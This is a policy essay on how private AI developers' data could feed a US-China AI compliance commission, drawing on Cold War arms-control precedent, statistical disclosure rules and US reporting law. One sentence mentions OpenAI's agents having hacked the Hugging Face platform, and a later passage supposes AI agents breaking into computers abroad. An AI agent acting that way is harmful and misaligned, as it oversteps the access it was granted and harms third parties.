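# Private AI developers' data and participation in state-to-state compliance commissions

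## Arms control commissions and why private ownership of AI matters

A compliance commission is a standing body of government delegations that privately discusses whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it. The best-known early example is the Standing Consultative Commission, which the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1972 to oversee their first agreements limiting nuclear arms. When one government saw something on the other's territory that looked like a breach, its delegates asked about it at the commission's meetings in Geneva. The other side then explained the activity, changed its behaviour or flatly denied the breach.

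No government has announced a commission of this kind for artificial intelligence. The United States and China began official talks on AI in 2026, and some observers compare one result, a channel for reporting incidents, to the Cold War "red telephone". The comparison is imperfect because private companies own most of the advanced AI models and much of the equipment that trains them, whereas governments controlled the missiles, silos and radars discussed in the old commission. A government asked about AI by another government would therefore often have to ask a company first.

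### The Standing Consultative Commission

American negotiators proposed a permanent commission in the preliminary arms talks of late 1969, before there was any agreement to comply with, and the Soviet side agreed. The proposal became Article XIII of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 26 May 1972, which restricted defences against long-range missiles. A companion deal, the Interim Agreement on offensive missiles, used the same commission. The two governments established the body in a memorandum of 21 December 1972, and on 30 May 1973 its commissioners signed the Standing Consultative Commission (1973) protocol that brought its regulations into force.

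Those regulations are nine short paragraphs long and appear in full in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), the fullest public account of how the commission worked. (SALT stands for the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks.) Each government sent a commissioner, a deputy and whatever staff it chose. The delegations met at least twice a year, and either commissioner could call an extra session. Apart from certain agreed notifications, such as counts of dismantled launchers, each side volunteered the information it thought the other needed to feel confident.

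Under Paragraph 8, the privacy rule, the commission met in private and could publish its proceedings only if both commissioners expressly consented. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner in 1979, told the senators that this had made for fairly candid exchanges. His predecessor Sidney Graybeal said it let the two sides clear up an ambiguous situation before outsiders decided that it was a violation and that the agreements were falling apart. Both men had run the body they were praising and were testifying while the Senate was considering the next treaty, so their praise warrants some caution.

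The rule was also looser than its wording suggests. Graybeal testified that the negotiators had made clear that no commissioner could veto a government's decision to publish. The United States released a paper on compliance in February 1978, and the Soviets objected the following month. They had already complained about American press articles that speculated about "violations" before a special session in early 1975.

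A declassified Standing Consultative Commission (1974) record gives a good idea of who attended its meetings. At 10:30 p.m. on 18 June 1974, the Soviet deputy commissioner, Victor Karpov, telephoned the US commissioner, Graybeal, to say that word had come from Moscow. Half an hour later, Graybeal was at the Soviet Mission with a brigadier general and a retired colonel. They met the Soviet commissioner, Brigadier General Ustinov, who was joined by Karpov, a colleague and an interpreter. The two sides settled a paragraph about where each could scrap old missile submarines. After a break for typing, they met again at 1:45 a.m. to check the English text against the Russian, and the commissioners initialled the documents. They agreed to tell the press that they had held a one-hour meeting and a two-hour meeting, without mentioning the time of night, to avoid speculation about the hurry.

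The record lists eleven commissioners, officials, military officers and interpreters across the two meetings, and identifies none of them as representing a company. Paragraph 5 of the regulations let each side invite any advisers and experts it thought necessary, so either side could have brought a company representative.

Before the United States raised a question with the Soviets, analysts compared intelligence findings with the text of the agreements, an interagency group reviewed anything doubtful, and the President decided whether to proceed. A senior intelligence officer travelled with the delegation to make sure that the wording of a question did not reveal how the United States had obtained its information.

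In 1973, for example, American intelligence spotted new silos of an unfamiliar design at Soviet launch sites. The Interim Agreement banned work on additional fixed launchers for intercontinental missiles, so new missile silos would have been a violation. The Soviet delegates replied that the silos were launch-control posts, built to survive an attack. Discussions continued through 1975 and 1976 as more intelligence came in, and the United States closed the matter in early 1977, satisfied that the Soviet answer was true. The Americans also suspected that the Soviets were using an air-defence radar to track ballistic missiles, which the ABM Treaty might have forbidden. The Soviets denied any forbidden testing, and the activity stopped a short time later.

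The Soviets also questioned American conduct. From 1973, American crews working on Minuteman missile silos covered them with prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet. The Soviets objected that the shelters hid the silos from their satellites. The Americans answered that the shelters kept the weather out, but in 1977 they decided to make the shelters almost half as large, and in May 1979, with the Soviets still unhappy, they stopped using them. Graybeal thought this was the only legitimate complaint the Soviets had made.

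The commission could not repair a badly drafted agreement. When the Soviets deployed the SS-19, a missile much larger than the Americans had hoped to allow, the delegates had no agreed definition of a "heavy" missile to apply, so they left the problem to the negotiators of the next treaty. Where the text did provide a usable standard, each government could investigate the matter itself and change its conduct if it chose. The President, for example, could have the shelters taken down because the Air Force owned them.

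Later treaties created similar bodies, including the Special Verification Commission for intermediate-range missiles and the Bilateral Consultative Commission under New START. In 1997, the United States and four former Soviet republics signed new regulations for the Standing Consultative Commission that kept the privacy rule.

### Who holds the evidence for an AI agreement

An AI agreement would cover different kinds of objects. *Compute* is the processing that chips do, which engineers count in arithmetic operations; the word also refers to the chips themselves. A *training run* is the computation, continuous or in stages, that produces a model from data. The *model weights* are the very large set of learned numbers that result from a training run, and anyone who copies them can run the model. A *developer* here is a company that trains advanced AI models.

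Suppose two governments promised to tell each other about every training run above 10²⁶ operations. An official would check whether a run exceeded that threshold by multiplying four numbers: how many chips it used, how many operations each chip can do per second, how many seconds the run lasted, and what share of their full speed the chips reached. With invented but not unrealistic figures (100,000 chips, 10¹⁵ operations per second, 100 days, 40 per cent), the total is about 3.5 × 10²⁶, well over the threshold.

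No single company necessarily has all four numbers. The chip maker knows each chip's speed, how many it sold and who bought them first. If the developer rented the chips, the cloud company that owns them knows how many it assigned to that customer and for how long, though perhaps not what the customer did with them. The developer has the logs of the run itself, along with the weights and the results of any safety tests. (Google is a developer, a cloud company and a chip designer all at once, which simplifies things in its case.)

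In the 1970s governments could learn much of what they needed without asking for it. Graybeal recalled that around 1966 American planners switched from limiting missiles to limiting launchers, because satellites and other remote sensors could count launchers more easily. Satellite images can also show a data centre and probably give some indication of its size, but they cannot show whether its chips were used to train one large model, train many small ones or answer customers' questions.

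Some earlier arms control also involved private property. Soviet inspectors monitored the Hercules company's rocket-motor plant in Utah, and the Chemical Weapons Convention extends well into the chemical industry. But a commission for an AI agreement would mostly discuss private property, which makes four parts of its work harder.

One problem with private ownership is obtaining the data. When the Soviets questioned a detail of how the United States had dismantled a radar site at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the American delegates showed them before-and-after photographs and needed no company's permission to do so. Officials who want a developer's training logs need a law, a contract or the developer's goodwill, and American policy on testing models has so far relied on goodwill. According to *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google to join White House AI safety meeting* (2026), the framework that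 the Trump administration completed last summer provides for voluntary tests, following a June executive order that made safety reviews opt-in.

A *declaration* is the formal statement of data that one government gives another under an agreement. The government vouches for the data, even if someone else supplied it. Such reports can be wrong even when they cover a government's own equipment. In the 1970s the Soviets reported that they had dismantled surplus launchers at a test range according to the agreed procedures, but American intelligence found that several did not fully meet them. The leftover launchers had no military importance, but the United States raised the matter because it wanted future reports to be accurate. A government that passes on a private developer's figures also risks making an inaccurate declaration, and it knows less about those figures than it would about its own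 equipment.

A third difficulty is that many of the people best able to explain an odd-looking training run work for developers. A delegation will want some of them as *company experts*, meaning employees who advise it or answer questions for it. A company expert may be explaining the conduct of an employer or, worse, a competitor, whereas an officer explaining a silo worked for the government that owned it.

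The hardest of the four is probably secrecy between rivals. Paragraph 8 kept the press and the public out of the old commission, but it did not keep information from the other delegation, which was there to receive it. Graybeal warned the Senate Foreign Relations Committee against letting the Soviets use the sessions to collect intelligence, by which he meant state secrets. With AI, the other delegation's government may be close to companies that would profit from what it hears. On 8 September 2026, three American agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported that the agencies thought Chinese officials were probably aware of it, and that China called the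 charge "groundless". Whether or not the charge is true, an American developer that believes it will hesitate to share its training data with a joint commission.

### The US–China talks in 2026

US-China talks on AI began with a summit in Beijing in May, where President Trump and President Xi agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The talks so far are about risks and incidents, and neither government has yet published limits that a commission could check.

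On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent presented the proposal as a communication channel rather than anything like a treaty. The American side kept export controls on AI chips out of the talks.

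Three days later, company chiefs addressed the UN Security Council. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked governments to start with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and then a global alert system. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for fast, shared reporting of incidents, and said OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform that OpenAI's agents had hacked in July, worried more about a few companies and countries controlling the technology. Roytburg (2026) points out in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that a few well-funded companies can most easily afford the extensive testing and verification that Amodei and Altman favour. Such testing may still be a good idea, but governments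 have reason not to let the largest developers write the rules on their own.

Trump posted on 24 September that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Late the next day, the White House announced that the United States and China had agreed on a dialogue and on a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The Chinese State Council confirmed both in a nearly identical statement, reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), but used "AI" where the American statement used "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

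An alert channel is much more limited than a compliance commission. A government uses the channel to report its own problems, whereas a commission lets the other government ask questions. Still, one body can handle both. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to warn each other of certain nuclear accidents and incidents. They founded their commission the following year, and it later took charge of that agreement and negotiated a protocol to speed up the warnings.

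The two governments held more meetings in November but gave few details. In a speech on the 10th, Bessent said that the dialogue would set up the channel and share methods of testing models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, they still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the 19th and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans,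 Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side had explained how that would work as of 28 November (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

Companies have been close to these talks all year but have had no formal role in them. American business leaders joined part of the May summit, according to a White House readout quoted by Fox News (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that Altman and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, were on the expected guest list for the September state dinner. Stanciuc relays a Nikkei report that American officials meant to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats, which is the closest companies have come to being given a task. But the published wording on the dialogue and the channel mentions no company, and Lim and Kok listed private-sector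 involvement among the things still missing.

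## Choosing which data to declare: company records or national totals

Before asking developers for anything, the two governments must decide what their declarations will contain. They could exchange *firm-level data*, meaning data about one company, site, model or training run, or *state-certified totals*, meaning national sums that each government compiles from company reports and vouches for without revealing any company's figure. Coded records are a middle option that describes each training run separately but omits the developer's name.

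More detailed declarations make violations harder to hide, but they also give the other side more to copy. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call this the transparency–security tradeoff and consider it the central political problem for some of the agreements they study. National totals contain less detail than company records, but they often fail to show whether anyone broke the rule. They may not keep much secret either, because the industry has so few large companies.

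### The data an agreement could cover

The table lists eight kinds of data that negotiators might consider. The sensitivity ratings are illustrative and apply to cases where the data reaches a rival company or a government willing to help such a company.

| Data item | Who holds it | What it helps a government check | Commercial sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip holdings | The chips' owner; chip makers and exporters have sales records | Whether a country has more computing capacity than it declared | Low to medium: shows how fast a company is expanding |
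| Cluster locations | The data centre's operator; the power supplier knows some of them | Where to inspect, and whether a site is missing from the list | Low for very large sites, higher for planned ones |
| Compute per training run | The developer; a cloud company can estimate it | Whether a run exceeded a limit | Medium to high: suggests the cost and scale of the next model |
| Model identifiers | The developer | Which runs and tests belong to the same model | Low after release, high before |
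| Safety test results | The developer, an outside tester or a government institute | Whether the developer tested a model, and what it could do | Medium for a pass or fail, high for full results |
| Incident reports | The developer, and sometimes the victim | Whether a government gave a warning it had promised | Medium to high: lawsuits and bad publicity |
| Training code | The developer | Whether a run used forbidden methods | Very high |
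| Model weights | The developer, and any cloud company that stores them | Whether the model that testers examined is the one that came out of the run | Highest: a copy is the product |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates declarations about owning compute from declarations about using it. Under its scheme, any organisation that owned or used thousands of advanced chips would make the relevant declarations. Ownership declarations would list the organisation's large clusters, and use declarations would cover what the clusters did, including the weights, the training code, and the data used to train the model and serve its users.

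They think ownership data is less sensitive than declarations of use, which would reveal what gives a developer its lead. A hostile government could use a list of data centres to pick military targets, but they point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite a similar danger. The comparison holds reasonably well for the largest data centres, which foreign intelligence agencies can probably find anyway. It is less reassuring for a site that a company is still negotiating to buy, because the danger there is that a rival developer will outbid it.

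*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that would halt work towards AI far more capable than people, has a more detailed list. Within 120 days of it taking effect, each government would submit a register of every cluster with more capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025). The register would give the chips' location, type, number and connections, with serial numbers where available, and governments would update it at least every 90 days. Before any training run above 10²² operations began, they would also report it and submit all of its code and training data, with an estimate of the total operations. American and Chinese inspectors would then have to approve the run in writing, at the site.

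The draft's 16-chip threshold applies to a cluster's speed in operations per second, while its 10²² threshold applies to the total operations in a run. The two are related because 16 H100s would need about a week to do 10²² operations. A government that knows where the fast clusters are can work out which of them could have finished a forbidden run in the time available.

Baker and colleagues would use technology that lets a checker learn whether a model complied without copying it. Under the draft treaty, the staff of a joint technical body would look at code and data under supervision. Neither scheme has one government simply send a developer's weights to another, but the joint body would share information about declared runs with both Washington and Beijing, and that would alarm many American developers.

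A less ambitious agreement could require much less data. To compare a run with a limit, a delegation needs to know the run's size, and the dates and site help it judge whether the stated size is plausible. The code and weights matter mainly if the delegation doubts the stated size and wants someone to repeat part of the computation. Only a few runs will raise that doubt, so there is little reason to include the code and weights, which are the most valuable items, in every routine declaration.

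### What a national total hides

Suppose that an agreement limits each training run to 10²⁷ operations. At the end of the year, a government certifies that its developers used 10²⁸ operations for training. Twenty lawful runs of 5 × 10²⁶ operations would produce that total, but so would nine such runs and one of 5.5 × 10²⁷, more than five times the limit. The other delegation cannot tell from this total which of these happened.

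Reporting the number of runs along with the total would prove that someone broke the limit only if the average run were above it. If the government reported twenty runs, the total would still be consistent with nineteen runs of 2 × 10²⁶ and one of 6.2 × 10²⁷.

The government could instead declare how many of its runs fall in each size range, for example fourteen below 5 × 10²⁶, six between that and 10²⁷, and none above. This at least addresses the rule, but the counts are the government's own conclusion, and a government that wanted to hide an unlawful run would still report none in the top range.

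Separate records are harder to fake because they contain details the other side may be able to check. The record of a run includes its dates, site and number of chips, and the other side may have satellite images of the site or a good estimate of how many chips would fit there. It could do much less to check a certified total of operations. In the 1970s, American intelligence was able to find fault with Soviet reports about dismantled launchers because the reports concerned particular launchers at a known test range.

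National totals are good evidence of compliance with national limits. If two governments agreed to cap the number of advanced chips in each country, the delegates would need each country's total, and a breakdown by company would be useful only for checking that total.

### What a national total gives away

A national total can also reveal too much about individual firms. Suppose three firms use 4, 3 and 0.2 units of compute in a year, and their government publishes the total, 7.2. The second-largest firm can subtract its own 3 and learn that the largest used at most 4.2, which is only 5 per cent above the true figure.

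If five firms instead use 4, 3, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 units, the total is 10. The second-largest firm can subtract its own 3 units to get 7, but this estimate of the largest firm's use is 75 per cent too high. The largest firm uses 4 units in both cases, but in the second case the three smaller firms' use partly conceals its figure.

Statistical offices face this problem whenever they publish sales or output for an industry with few companies. sdcTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, a guide to protecting such tables, recommends the p% rule. Call the total X and the two largest contributions x₁ and x₂. The total is unsafe if

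X − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) × x₁

The office subtracts the two largest firms' figures from the total and withholds the total if the remainder is less than p per cent of the largest firm's figure. The office chooses p. The largest firm used 4 in both examples, so if p were 10, an illustrative value, the remainder would have to be at least 0.4. The three-firm total leaves only 0.2, so the office would withhold it. The five-firm total leaves 3, so the office could publish it.

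Testing the second-largest firm's estimate of the largest firm's compute is enough, because if the largest firm is safe from the second-largest, every firm is safe from any other single firm. When one firm estimates another's compute by subtracting its own from the national total, its error equals the combined compute of all the other firms. That error is smallest when the two firms are the top two, and smallest as a percentage when the target is the largest.

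Simpler rules do not catch the danger. Many offices refuse to publish a total with fewer than three contributors, and some also refuse if one contributor accounts for more than, say, 90 per cent of it. The three-firm example passes both tests because its largest firm accounts for only 56 per cent.

The basic p% rule assumes that nobody knows more than one firm's figure. This assumption is weak for AI, because one cloud company may serve several developers and one chip maker may supply nearly all of them. In the five-firm example, a supplier that knew the figures 3, 1.5 and 1 could subtract them from the total of 10 and get 4.5, which is 12.5 per cent above the largest firm's true figure of 4. sdcTools mentions a similar case in which 99 of 100 companies publish their own figures, so anyone can work out the hundredth by subtraction.

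A national total may be fairly harmless in the hands of a foreign government but quite revealing to a domestic rival. In a compliance commission, the foreign delegation would be the first to receive the total, and it would have no figure of its own to subtract. From 7.2 alone, it could conclude only that the largest firm used at most 7.2, which is 80 per cent too high. It could set a tighter limit if it had learned another firm's figure from the press or from spies. A company expert on the home delegation, however, would already know one firm's figure. If the second firm's engineer attends the meeting and hears the total, that engineer can subtract the firm's own figure immediately.

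Repeated declarations make it easier to work out a company's figures by subtraction. If a country's chip total rises by 100,000 in a quarter when only one company opened a large data centre, others can roughly estimate the size of that data centre. Subtraction can also reveal a hidden figure within a single table. In an example from sdcTools, a statistical office hides the output of one branch of an industry but publishes the industry's total of €56,600 million and the other two branches' figures, €47,600 million and €8,002 million. Anyone can calculate that the hidden figure is €998 million. To prevent this, the office has to hide a second figure, even though publishing that figure would be harmless on its own.

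A treaty would probably also make it harder to keep p secret, which sdcTools considers essential. A firm that knew the office always used a p of 10 could infer from the publication of the five-firm total that its estimate of 7 was at least 10 per cent too high, and lower it to about 6.4. A statistical office can keep p to itself, but an agreement that let governments withhold unsafe totals would presumably have to define "unsafe", so both delegations would know p.

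Companies' trust in these protections affects the quality of what they report. The UK Government Analysis Function's *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys* (2026) warns that recent business data may be very valuable to competitors, and that companies may supply poor information if they do not trust the statistical office, even when the law obliges them to reply. British law on business surveys is also stricter than a minimum of three businesses per figure, because the office should not reveal the exact number of businesses behind a figure if there are fewer than five.

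Totals for the largest training runs would probably fail the p% rule in most years, because so few companies carry out such runs. Totals for chips should pass more often, since cloud companies, banks, universities and many others own chips too.

### Coded records without names

Coded records solve the main problem with totals, because delegates can compare each run with the limit. An entry might read "run 14, 6 × 10²⁶ operations, March to May, tested before release." If the other delegation had a question about run 14, it would ask the *national authority*, the government office that collects company data and deals with the other party. The authority would look up the developer's name, put the question to the company and bring back an answer.

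The names may not stay hidden for long. If a developer releases a much larger model in June, most people in the industry will guess who did the largest run of March to May. The national authority can make guessing harder by giving sizes in ranges and dates by quarter. It should also assign the codes at random. If it produced them from the companies' names with a standard formula, a foreign analyst could apply the formula to every likely developer's name and look for matches.

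It also has to decide whether a developer keeps the same code from year to year. A permanent code lets the other side follow a developer's growth and notice odd changes, but it builds up a history that is likely to fit only one company. New codes each year protect the company better but make patterns harder to see. For a limit on single runs, new codes are probably good enough, provided the national authority keeps the key.

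A developer might also try to stay under the limit by reporting 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations as two runs of 6 × 10²⁶, one for a model's initial training and another for its later training. A coded model identifier on both entries would show that they belong to the same model. Negotiators would still have to decide whether the two stages count together, and they could reasonably disagree. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets a separate, lower limit for the later training of existing models.

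Splitting work between cloud companies is harder to spot, because each company sees only its own part. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) suggest having cloud companies share customer information, as banks do to detect fraud. This would help the national authority, but competing cloud companies would learn more about each other's customers.

### How the chemical weapons and ozone treaties handle company data

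The Chemical Weapons Convention requires both national totals and site declarations. Its Annex on Chemicals sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists, or schedules, and its Verification Annex sets out what governments must declare about each. For each chemical on Schedule 2, which covers substances with some commercial uses, a government declares how much the whole country produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported, and breaks the trade figures down by country. It also declares every plant site that handled more than a set amount, with the site's name, owner and location.

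For Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry makes in large quantities, the threshold for declaring a site is 30 tonnes of production a year. Routine declarations give each plant's output as a range, from 30 to 200 tonnes at the lowest to more than 100,000 tonnes at the highest. From these declarations, the treaty's inspectors learn where the plants are and roughly how much each one produces, but not the exact amount.

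Site declarations give inspectors specific places to visit, and national totals make it possible to compare one country's reported exports with another's reported imports. An AI agreement could use national totals for chips in the same way, since chip shipments across borders are also documented.

The US government treats much of the company information it declares under the Chemical Weapons Convention as commercially sensitive, but still submits it. Under the US Bureau of Export Administration's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations*, *confidential business information* (trade secrets and other data a company keeps from rivals) includes any operating figure that identifies the type or quantity of chemicals a plant uses. US policy was to mark all facility information in declarations as "protected" and send it to the treaty organisation in The Hague, which may give certain confidential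 data to other member governments on request.

That is an encouraging precedent for firm-level declarations, but chemical companies had less to lose, because the tonnage of a common industrial chemical at one plant reveals little about how a company makes its best products. Disclosing the size of an AI developer's biggest training run may reveal a good deal about its next one.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mostly limits national totals. Governments multiply the tonnes of each substance by a measure of how much ozone it destroys, then add the results for a group of substances. If a country has only one or two makers of a substance, the national figure for that substance is close to a company record.

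At their first meeting, in 1989, the parties decided that governments must still report each substance separately, even if their country has few producers. A government that considers a figure confidential can require the treaty's secretariat to keep it secret, and the secretariat then publishes only combined figures that do not reveal it. Another government can see the confidential figure if it promises in writing not to disclose it.

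A cap on national computing capacity could use the same arithmetic. The draft superintelligence treaty already converts different chips into "H100-equivalents", based on the H100's speed of 989 trillion operations per second. A government could report one weighted total to the public and give the other delegation the separate figures in confidence.

### Checking company reports before vouching for them

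A state-certified total is only as reliable as the company reports behind it. If the national authority just adds up the figures developers send in, it can certify only the arithmetic. Even with the legal power to demand company records, it needs an independent way to test them before it can vouch for the data.

First, companies need to count the same thing. *Collecting Information at the National Level for Declaration* (Tanzman and Kellman, 2000) recommends uniform records for chemical plants because officials have to combine the plants' data. Denmark sent its companies questionnaires, and Japan required plants to keep a diary in a set form. Officials also need time to check the reports before the treaty's deadline, so Sweden asked companies for the previous year's figures by 15 January.

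For AI, a uniform format has to settle technical details such as how to count operations. Chips generally do more operations per second when they use less precise numbers, so two developers could report very different totals for similar runs. The draft treaty would have governments count either the equivalent number of operations at one standard precision or the number actually carried out, whichever is higher.

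The next step is to compare one company's report with another's. Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud companies calculate each customer's compute by multiplying the number of chips, their speed, the time they ran and the share of full speed they reached. The companies would use their logs of which chips they assigned to each customer, then check the result against the chip-hours billed. A cloud company that cannot measure the share of full speed can assume a standard value or estimate the share from power use.

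In a hypothetical check, a developer reports a run of 10²⁶ operations, while its cloud company's bills show 100,000 chips for 100 days, or 240 million chip-hours. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, those chips could have done about 8.6 × 10²⁶ operations at full speed, so the developer is claiming to have used only 12 per cent of the capacity it paid for. There may be an innocent reason, such as a failed run or a long wait for other equipment, but the national authority should find out the reason before it certifies the number.

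The bills are also useful when nobody knows exactly how hard the chips worked. These chips could have performed at most 8.6 × 10²⁶ operations in the time, so they could not have broken a limit of 10²⁷ on their own. Scher and Thiergart (2024) extend this reasoning to whole data centres in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The operator keeps a register of what its chips did, someone verifies it, and the operator then tries to show that too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to allow a violation.

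To continue with invented figures, 100,000 chips provide 876 million chip-hours in a year. If the operator can account for 700 million of them, the remaining 176 million could have produced at most 6.3 × 10²⁶ operations, again below the limit of 10²⁷. Two such data centres could together have exceeded the limit in their unexplained hours, so the national authority has to add up the unexplained chip-hours across the country. In this case the other delegation needs the national total, which reveals little about any developer's plans.

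Scher and Thiergart expect proving the 700 million to be difficult against a capable government, partly because repeating a sample of the work requires a data centre that both sides trust. Officials checking their own country's companies have an easier job because they can look at records they would never show a foreign inspector.

They also have to check that the chips exist. American export filings record how many chips a company has shipped over time, not how many are in a building today, and the general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. Inspectors who visit the building can also be deceived. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. As Avellar and Grunewald describe the alleged scheme, the conspirators set up dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers to satisfy inspectors,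 and one posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing whether the machines run.

All of these checks test whether reports are correct. A national authority must also check whether they are complete, because a company that hides a cluster will not submit that cluster's bills. Under the draft treaty, governments could search for missing clusters through sales records and interviews with people who build data centres. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) examines another method: accounting for known electricity use across the national grid and estimating how much undeclared computing the remainder could power. It leaves out sites that generate their own power, which is an important gap if a developer or government is trying to avoid attention.

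The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, is the obvious American agency to do this work, but it is short of staff and money and its technology is outdated. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even the $450 million requested for 2027 would fully solve the problem. They suggest licensing private auditors to do some of the checking. No licensing system exists yet, and these proposals deal with chips sold abroad, so a national authority would have to adapt them for domestic developers.

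Given these limits, a government should probably not give every figure the same guarantee. It could, for example, mark each one as reported by the company, checked against a second company's records, or confirmed on site. A scheme like this would save the government from having to defend in the commission a number it had never properly examined.

### Matching the data to the obligation

For a limit on individual training runs, coded records are the best starting point, and a national total is nearly useless. Each entry needs to include the run's size, its approximate dates and a model code. The national authority can withhold the developer's name unless it is needed to answer a question.

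A cap on a country's chips requires a declared national total and a register of large sites. The register has to include firm-level data, at least for addresses, because inspectors can't visit a site listed only by a code number. This disclosure should be tolerable for the biggest data centres. If the agreement sets a sensible minimum size for the register, smaller sites could be counted only in the total.

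If governments promise that developers will test models before release, a coded entry for each model could show the date, the type of test and whether the model passed. The national authority or the tester can keep the full results, since these may show how to misuse the model.

Incident alerts are harder to keep anonymous. If a company's AI agents are breaking into computers in the other country, or someone has stolen a model's weights, defenders there need to know which model is involved, and that will usually identify the developer. For an accident that stayed inside one laboratory, a description without names may be enough.

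Some promises cannot be verified with any of these records. The ban on using AI to make biological weapons that Amodei proposed to the Security Council, for example, would restrict what AI is used for rather than how much compute is used. Avellar and Grunewald caution that this kind of work may not need an exceptional amount of compute, so a violation could leave an ordinary company's total looking normal, or take place in a run too small to declare.

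## Giving the US government power to collect and share the data

If the United States promises to declare every training run above 10²⁶ operations, officials will need legal power to make American developers report those runs. They will also need legal power to share those reports with a foreign government, which the statute that lets them collect the data may forbid.

Most US legal debate so far has been about collecting developers' data. The federal government plausibly has the power to demand reports from developers, although lawyers dispute how far that power goes and Congress has lately renewed it for only months at a time. Its power to send those reports abroad has a weaker legal basis, because Congress wrote the relevant laws mainly to stop officials from revealing company data.

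### The information power in the Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950 to help the Truman administration supply the Korean War. The Act originally granted seven sets of powers, and Taxpayers for Common Sense note that Congress let four of them expire in 1953, including the power to requisition property. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the three titles that remain. Title I lets the President make companies accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work. Title III authorizes loans, purchases and subsidies. Title VII contains definitions and various other powers, including the power to obtain information under section 705.

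Under section 705, the President can require companies to submit reports and keep records, inspect their books and premises (subject to the law on warrants), and take sworn testimony. Anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. A 2012 executive order delegates these powers to the Commerce Department, where the Bureau of Industry and Security mostly uses them to survey industries that matter to defence. The Bureau last surveyed the AI industry in 1994, according to *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024).

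President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, used the Act to require ongoing reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, very capable general-purpose models. Until Commerce wrote a better definition, the order applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

Developers had to report their training activities, who held the model weights, how they protected the training and the weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things. Anyone with a computing cluster had to report its location and total capacity if it could perform at least 10²⁰ operations per second, roughly the top speed of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At 40 per cent of full speed, a cluster at that threshold would take about 29 days to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations.

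By 29 January 2024, Commerce had begun requiring reports, but it published almost nothing about what it was asking. In September 2024 the Bureau proposed a permanent rule. Companies would have had to report every quarter on any training run above 10²⁶ operations, or any cluster above the size threshold, that they had under way or planned for the next six months. The Bureau would then have sent each company questions to answer within 30 days. Officials expected the rule to affect no more than about 15 companies.

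President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, and Commerce never finalized the proposed rule, so developers have no duty to report under either one. The proposed rule is still a useful draft of the part of an AI statute that covers data collection. Under it, developers would have told officials in advance about the runs an agreement is likely to cover, and officials could have asked follow-up questions about each run's size and dates. The rule did not provide for sharing the answers with another government.

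### The dispute over whether the Act covers AI

Bullock and colleagues think the Act does cover AI reporting. Section 705 lets the President collect information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" as he considers necessary to administer the Act. Congress has also widened the Act's definition of national defence several times, so it now includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure. The concern that a model could help someone attack the power grid fits this definition fairly easily.

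Republican officials, libertarian commentators and some industry lobbyists objected to the 2023 order, arguing that the Act is about production rather than restriction and that AI is not a national emergency. Bullock and colleagues call both arguments legally dubious, which seems right. A duty to answer questions does not restrict what a company may build, and section 705 does not require the President to declare an emergency first.

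The critics have a stronger argument from past practice. Commerce has mostly used section 705 for occasional surveys of an industry's capacity, and a permanent duty to report each new product considerably extends that practice. No court decided the question before Trump revoked the order.

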